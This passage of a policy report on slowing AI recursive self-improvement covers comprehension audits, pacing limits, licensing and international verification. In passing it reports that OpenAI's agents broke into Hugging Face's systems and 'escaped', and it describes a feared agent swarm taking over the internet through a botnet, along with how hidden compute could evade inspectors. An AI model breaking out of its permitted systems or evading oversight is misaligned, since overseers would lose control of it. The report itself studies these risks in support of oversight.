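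4. For every important question about the design, the code and the process, at least one person has to show thorough understanding. Nobody has to explain why the neural network itself behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows.
5. If the team fails, the lab must stop releasing or internally using anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would cost that part of the lab its authority to release anything.

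The lab could appeal. It would not be allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a team would fail on a share f of the lab's work, and auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 25% of a lab's work has the problem auditors are looking for, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one affected piece. If only 5% has the problem, the chance falls to 58%, and the auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Random audits are much worse at finding a single dangerous flaw. If a lab produced 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and one contained a serious flaw, 17 audits would have a 1.7% chance of even selecting that piece.

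People can also understand a change thoroughly and still be wrong about how it will affect a model's goals. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects write fewer comments per line of code as output grows. This is evidence that review is becoming less thorough, but it doesn't show that comprehension audits would solve the problem.

Still, this is one of the more promising proposals, because it directly tests whether staff understand the work they approve. It would also limit how fast the lab could progress, since the lab could use only the research its staff could explain, however much the AI produced. A lab running full RSI would find these audits very hard to pass, because people would have to keep up with work they had no part in.

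### Isolation, speed limits and permission

Running automated research on networks with no physical connection to the outside would have blocked the route OpenAI's agents took into Hugging Face's systems. But AI on an isolated network can still build a better successor, and any fault in that successor will remain when the lab deploys it outside the network.

A limit on how fast capabilities may rise would need a precise rule, which Chan and colleagues do not work out. Suppose a law allowed a lab's best model to gain 20 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lab improving at 28.8 points a year, the rate Anthropic estimated in April, would use up its allowance in about eight months and have four months left for checking. At ten times the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, the allowance would last less than seven weeks.

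Progress is hard to measure, and analysts already disagree about how fast Anthropic is improving on that index. A lab could stay under the limit by training less for the benchmarks, and a dangerous skill could improve sharply while the overall score barely changed.

A mandatory delay before a lab may use a new model for AI research would be easier to check. Bodkin and colleagues attribute this idea to Lifland and other forecasters. If every generation had to wait three months, there could be at most about four a year, however good the AI became. Going by Ord's work on generation time, this would help because a fixed minimum time for each round keeps the rounds from getting shorter and shorter. However, inspectors would have to verify that the lab left the new model idle, and a single generation could still be a very large jump.

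Requiring permission before each scale-up is the strongest of these tools. A lab would have to present its evidence before it started a big training run or gave AI a larger share of the research, and officials could refuse before any harm occurred. Officials would need to have the procedure ready in advance. The FRONTIER Act gives them 180 days to write each of its main sets of rules. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is today, the field would advance in that time as much as it now does in about five years.

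Critics have good reasons to worry about licensing. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that it could come to protect established companies from competition. That objection is weaker if only the few frontier labs need permission, because a new company could grow for years before the rule applied to it. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration with the power to block a lab's revenue could extract political concessions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, although it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech.

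Conner's proposal would address some of these concerns. He wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A power designed this way could cover scale-ups inside a lab as well as releases.

### Where should the line go?

Most of these duties need a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. The Institute for Security and Technology is working with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify thresholds that officials could act on. As part of that project, Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the danger depends on how a lab uses a model as well as how capable the model is. A model that suggests experiments to a researcher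 needs less oversight than the same model with permission to launch training runs.

Compute is the easiest quantity to measure, and a lab knows how much it will use before training starts. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that compute is only an initial screen. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a lab could build an equally capable model a year later with a third of the compute and fall below a fixed limit. If AI doubled the pace of those gains, the lab would need only a ninth. Labs can also improve a model after the main training run with very little extra compute.

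In Field and colleagues' interviews, 20 of the 25 researchers named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the same study, count 14 who rated it serious or higher. Claude sorted the answers for that chart, so neither number is exact. Seventeen of the researchers expected labs or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. The 25 were split over "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

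One forecaster objected to precise limits, telling the interviewers, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A researcher at a frontier lab expected verification to be extremely difficult. Others worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing. A former lab researcher considered red lines the crudest possible form of supervision but also the most trustworthy.

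Almost all of the interviewees favoured more transparency, including most of the sceptics. Transparency is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't establish when a lab should stop. The sample was small, and the interviews predate most of the recent acceleration in AI progress.

A government could set different thresholds for different requirements. Reporting could start at a low threshold, because a false alarm would mean little more than paperwork for the lab. Resident inspectors could arrive once AI did a substantial share of a frontier lab's research. A requirement to get permission could depend on several signs together, such as faster progress, less human review and an AI system's ability to start its own training runs. The thresholds would still be hard to define, but a mistake in any one of them would do less harm.

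### Who would do less, and who would do more?

Ball doubts that officials could write good safety standards for automated AI research today, and thinks trying would probably make safety worse. Better AI will change what standards can achieve and what people want from them. For now, he thinks the best option is to trust the labs, provided that someone checks what they say.

Ball would have private organisations, under federal oversight, verify that labs follow their own safety policies, much as accounting firms audit public companies. They would also report to the government on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. Congress could require this, or an insurer could make it a condition of covering a lab. Ball acknowledges that verifiers might become too friendly with the industry, charge more than new companies can afford, or treat the checks as a formality.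 He also discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

Ball is right that a bad technical standard could be worse than none, and private verifiers could probably hire experts faster than a government agency. But if verifiers check a lab only against its own promises, the lab has a reason to promise less. Anthropic, for example, could drop its pledge to pause and still pass the checks. In February, Ball also expected independent verification to be ready in a year or two, which may be too slow if the pace of progress has since doubled.

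The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants governments to act now. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asks countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI until research has made it safe. The UN's human rights chief has urged the same. Brakel welcomes the labs' offer of on-site inspectors but says governments must not shield the companies from liability in return.

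The demand puts the burden of proof on the companies, which makes sense when a mistake could harm everyone. But it doesn't specify how much AI help a lab could still use. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a ban on any AI help would transform how the company works, while a ban on only full recursive self-improvement would change nothing today. Officials could enforce the demand through a mandatory delay or a comprehension test.

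On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers.

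A court order would not need a new law, and it could stop all five companies at once, so none of them would lose ground to the others by complying. But a judge would have to decide which development counts as too advanced, with less technical help than a regulator would have. The companies would surely appeal, and a two-year case could end after the decision it was meant to influence had been made. Even an unsuccessful suit might be useful if it got far enough to make the companies hand over internal documents about how they plan to automate their research.

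## Could countries agree to slow down, and check one another?

A veto in one country has little effect on a lab in another, so slowing recursive self-improvement (RSI) everywhere would take an international agreement. Governments could probably learn to check compliance with a limit on very large training runs, though they haven't built most of the equipment they would need. A ban on RSI would be much harder to check, because AI can improve its software on chips a country already owns. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to slow down.

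### What are people asking for?

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. It said that well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need proof that the others had stopped. It promised to help develop the verification systems. The offer doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down until those systems exist, but governments can use it to see what they need to build.

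Amodei's essay of September 12 went further. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that as recently as January he thought a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research dramatically and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

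Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Labs could keep training models but would have to take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because studying the models of that time to prevent today's dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

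On November 30, Dario Amodei said Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI's Pachocki has also called for international coordination. He and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-authored Chan and colleagues' paper, which urges governments to negotiate agreements against destabilising AI development and to fund research on verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply.

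Political leaders have asked for less. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on September 21, they make three requests:

- Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

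The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

In the statement, the leaders don't mention recursive self-improvement or ask anyone to slow down. Their most useful idea is the institution, but they promise only to explore it. Brakel calls the proposal an excellent first step and wants countries to invest now in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China.

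The heads of major AI companies also pleaded with the UN for regulation on September 23, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The article reports that Amodei told the meeting AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly.

### Too weak, or too convenient?

Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei should stop the research he fears, especially work on AI that builds its own successors. She finds his essay vague about everything except the evaluators. She also doubts that labs can contain such research safely, given that OpenAI's agents have already escaped.

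Olson offers two precedents for stopping. In 1974, leading biologists voluntarily halted certain gene-splicing experiments, and the United Arab Emirates later agreed not to enrich uranium. Both are encouraging, but neither closely matches the AI race. The biologists weren't running companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Emirates got American help with nuclear power in return. A country that gave up RSI might want something comparable, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits if another country later developed it safely.

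The 14-day wait has drawn even harsher criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 instead of stopping. If AI reaches the level he fears after six more generations of Claude, which he considers an optimistic assumption, waiting 14 days each time would delay it by 84 days.

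The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months over six generations of models, roughly the extra year or two he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter, because the lab's older models could continue the research while the new one was on hold. Häggström is right that the voluntary wait is tiny, but a similar rule with a longer delay could matter.

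Others, such as Karpf, see self-interest when the leading company calls for restraint. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A lab in second place, or a Chinese official, could read that as a proposal to preserve the current ranking. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the new limits to cost the company much.

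A proposal to slow down can serve Anthropic and still be good for everyone else, so the charge of self-interest doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea. It is a good reason to let somebody other than the leading lab write the rules. Olson thinks Anthropic could remain extremely valuable by concentrating on helping businesses use existing AI. If she is right, a real halt would cost the labs less than they fear.

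Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different complaint, that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks people can build AI safely. Someone who doubts that has much less reason to prefer pacing to a pause.

### What would an agreement have to settle?

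A pause on recursive self-improvement needs a trigger, a list of what it forbids, a judge and a way to end, and each of these is harder to write than it sounds.

A pause could start when the pace of AI progress doubles, a threshold Anthropic already uses in its own policy. But the pace is hard to measure. METR's estimates for a single cooperative company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and two rival governments could argue over such a number for longer than recursive self-improvement would take. A simpler trigger would be less accurate but quicker to apply, such as any lab letting AI systems launch training runs without a person's approval.

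The agreement must also say exactly what labs have to stop doing, since they would still need to serve customers, fix security flaws and study safety. A ban could cover training runs above a certain size and any use of the newest models to improve AI capabilities. Safety research would be the obvious loophole, since some of it also makes models more useful. States could narrow it by allowing safety research only on existing models and requiring labs to share the results.

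Someone has to decide whether a party has cheated and whether the pause should continue. If the United States and China each had one vote, a pause that lasted until both voted to end it would let either country hold the other back indefinitely. If instead the pause needed both votes to continue, either country could end it whenever it expected to win the race.

Ending a pause suddenly could be dangerous. If a lab normally triples its training compute every year and keeps buying chips during a one-year pause, its next training run could be three times as large as its last. Researchers would also have a year of untested ideas ready. To prevent a jump, the parties could raise the limits in small steps, with a safety check at each one.

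### What can inspectors see?

The chips and data centres used to develop AI are easier to monitor than the ideas behind it. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city.

| Part of AI development | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Most of it, because so few factories can do it |
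| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, including by satellite |
| What the chips are doing | Little, without devices or inspectors on site |
| Staff | Hiring and publications, plus whatever employees choose to reveal |
| Small experiments | Almost nothing |
| Algorithms | Nothing, until someone publishes, leaks or steals them |

Verification would start with the chips. Factories could register each chip they made, and inspectors could check where it went. Chips already sold would be harder to trace, especially smuggled ones. Inspectors would then look for undeclared data centres and find out how the declared ones were being used.

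Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying international agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do this, which they call layers:

1. **Features built into the chips** could record what a chip has been doing, or stop it doing unauthorised work.
2. **Network taps** could record data travelling between chips. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched.
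3. **Analogue sensors** could measure physical signs of activity, such as power use, that are difficult to fake with software.
4. **Whistleblower programmes** could protect and reward employees who reported cheating.
5. **Interviews** would let inspectors question researchers and engineers directly.
6. **Intelligence agencies** could look for secret sites and projects.

Using several layers of verification makes cheating much harder. If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, together they would catch it 98% of the time. Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent, but they warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Their study covers only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips.

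Inspections could also expose secrets. No government would let a rival's inspectors copy its best model or see which military projects used it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore examines ways to check compliance without revealing sensitive information. One approach is to rerun samples of a country's computing work on equipment both sides trust, and show inspectors only whether the results match what the country declared. The two sides would first have to agree on who builds that equipment, since either might hide something in it.

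### Why is RSI harder to check than a big training run?

A big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips working together for months, constantly exchanging data. By contrast, AI systems doing research each read and write text and code, much as they would for a paying customer. An inspector monitoring the power supply and network traffic might therefore mistake the research for ordinary commercial use.

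A lab could also do a lot of research with a small hidden share of its compute. If inspectors missed 1% of the compute behind Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers, that 1% would support 200,000 of them, or 20,000 if the estimate were ten times too high. Checks might therefore miss an entire secret research programme even if they were 99% complete.

That programme would still need compute to test its ideas. Inspectors will struggle to find its experiments if small ones are enough, but if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the programme would need much more hardware and be easier to spot. Nobody knows which is true. A software-driven explosion is also more plausible if small experiments are enough, so RSI is probably hardest to detect in the case where it is most dangerous.

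Automation would also make secret projects less likely to be reported, and full RSI would remove most of the potential witnesses. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it. If the project needs 500 people, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If AI does most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%.

This is a strong argument for setting limits early, while labs still need large staffs. States could also choose rules that are easier to check than a ban on AI research. For instance, a lab could lock each new model with two keys and give one to inspectors, so that nobody could use the model until a waiting period ended. A lab could still cheat by making a secret copy before locking the model, but inspectors would have one specific thing to look for.

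### How did the superpowers check missiles?

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify limits on complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, six years after talks began. They agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Inspectors visited declared sites at short notice and kept a constant watch outside one missile factory in each country until 2001.

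The INF Treaty was easier to verify than a limit on AI would be, because it banned every ground-launched missile in the range it covered. Finding one such missile proved a violation, whereas AI chips are legal and only some uses of them may be forbidden. The closest parallel to checking AI chips is the inspection of the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors measured what left the factory and could X-ray it, so they could identify the missile without learning its full design. Inspectors at an AI data centre would similarly need to check how the chips were being used without learning everything about the work done on them.

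Enforcement was slower. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Even at today's pace of AI progress, five years is a long time to argue about a violation. An AI agreement would need rules for responding to suspicious findings within days, for example by shutting down the disputed chips while both sides investigate.

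### Slow down, halt or threaten?

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, is the best-known plan for a managed slowdown. Chan and colleagues draw on it for verified agreements to pace AI and for ways to deter a country that scales up automated research. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, had used the name "Plan A" in 2025 for the case where governments have the will to reach a strong international agreement. In that case, they would mostly end the race, slow AI for perhaps ten years and spend heavily on safety.

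A slowdown would give people years to study each more capable generation of AI, without giving up the benefits for good. The biggest problem is keeping control for that long. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, the compute needed for a given model would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would then take two. Even if the agreement cut the yearly gain to 30%, the model would still need only about 7,000 chips. A long slowdown therefore has to limit research on algorithms as well as hardware, although inspectors see algorithm research least.

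The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, monitor those above 10^22, and require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. They would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

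These limits are very strict. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10^22 calculations and about five years to do 10^24. Someone cheating with one small hidden cluster could do little of the training the treaty bans. But the draft dates from November 2025, before AI did so much of the research. Today, 16 chips could run copies of a good open-weight model to look for better algorithms. A treaty that stopped all new training would leave those models in place, so it would have to rely much more on the ban on research.

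That ban is also the hardest part to accept, because governments would have to decide what computer science research people may do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that improvements in AI could make their plan less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. Still, the draft is useful because it specifies what a real halt would involve, which most calls for a halt don't do.

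Deterrence would not require an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country that tried to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. A rival would begin with spying and might then secretly damage training runs, launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bomb them. If every country expected this, none would gain by trying.

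A major power would probably consider sabotage if it expected to fall permanently behind. Unlike a treaty, a threat of sabotage can work between countries that don't trust each other. But it works only if a rival can tell when a country has crossed the line. An AI system improving its own software may look like normal business, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over nothing if it acted on suspicion. If each month carried a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within three years would be about 30%.

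Sabotage may also fail if the self-improvement loop can run on a small number of scattered chips. Threats would be safer if they were used to enforce an agreement, with inspectors establishing the facts before anyone acted. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments clarify whether and how they would deter a scale-up, which would at least make accidental conflict less likely.

### Where do the United States and China stand?

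The United States and China took a modest first step in late September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the talks were due to take place by November.

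Trump does not seem to want much more than this. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) says he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. On September 29, Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House to launch a voluntary accord. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump had rejected such cooperation by October 2, a week after agreeing to the talks.

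Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". The two accounts are compatible, since Trump might accept a narrow deal with China while opposing global rules. Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, without defining it.

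The clearest commitment concerned weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That could help prevent an accidental war, but it does not limit AI research inside a company.

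Xi has sounded more open to an agreement than Trump, and EconoTimes reports that Xi repeated in Shenzhen that people must keep AI under control. But that is not a promise to slow down, and China has its own reason to want the United States restrained, because it trails the United States in AI.

Chips are the biggest source of conflict. The summit between Trump and Xi left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States had tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

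US export controls already impose a kind of slowdown on China by limiting the chips its labs can buy. Amodei wants to keep them while the two countries coordinate on safety. Keeping them would lengthen the American lead, which would give US labs more time to slow down. But with the controls in place, China may see an agreement to limit computing power as a way to make its disadvantage permanent. The controls also encourage smuggling, and inspectors would later have to find every smuggled chip.

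Other governments are trying to keep the subject under discussion. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (November 9, 2026) reaffirms a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available. Such statements can't bind the United States and China, which have the leading labs, but the signatories could fund verification research and test the equipment in their own data centres. The United States and China could then build on that work if they later wanted a deal.

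The incident channel is the most promising thing the two governments have now. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share incident reports, develop norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion, and run war games to practise responding to one. The United States and China could begin by promising to tell each other when AI starts doing an agreed share of the research at one of their leading labs. Neither could verify the other's reports at first, but they would have to agree on what to count, and any later treaty would need the same definitions.
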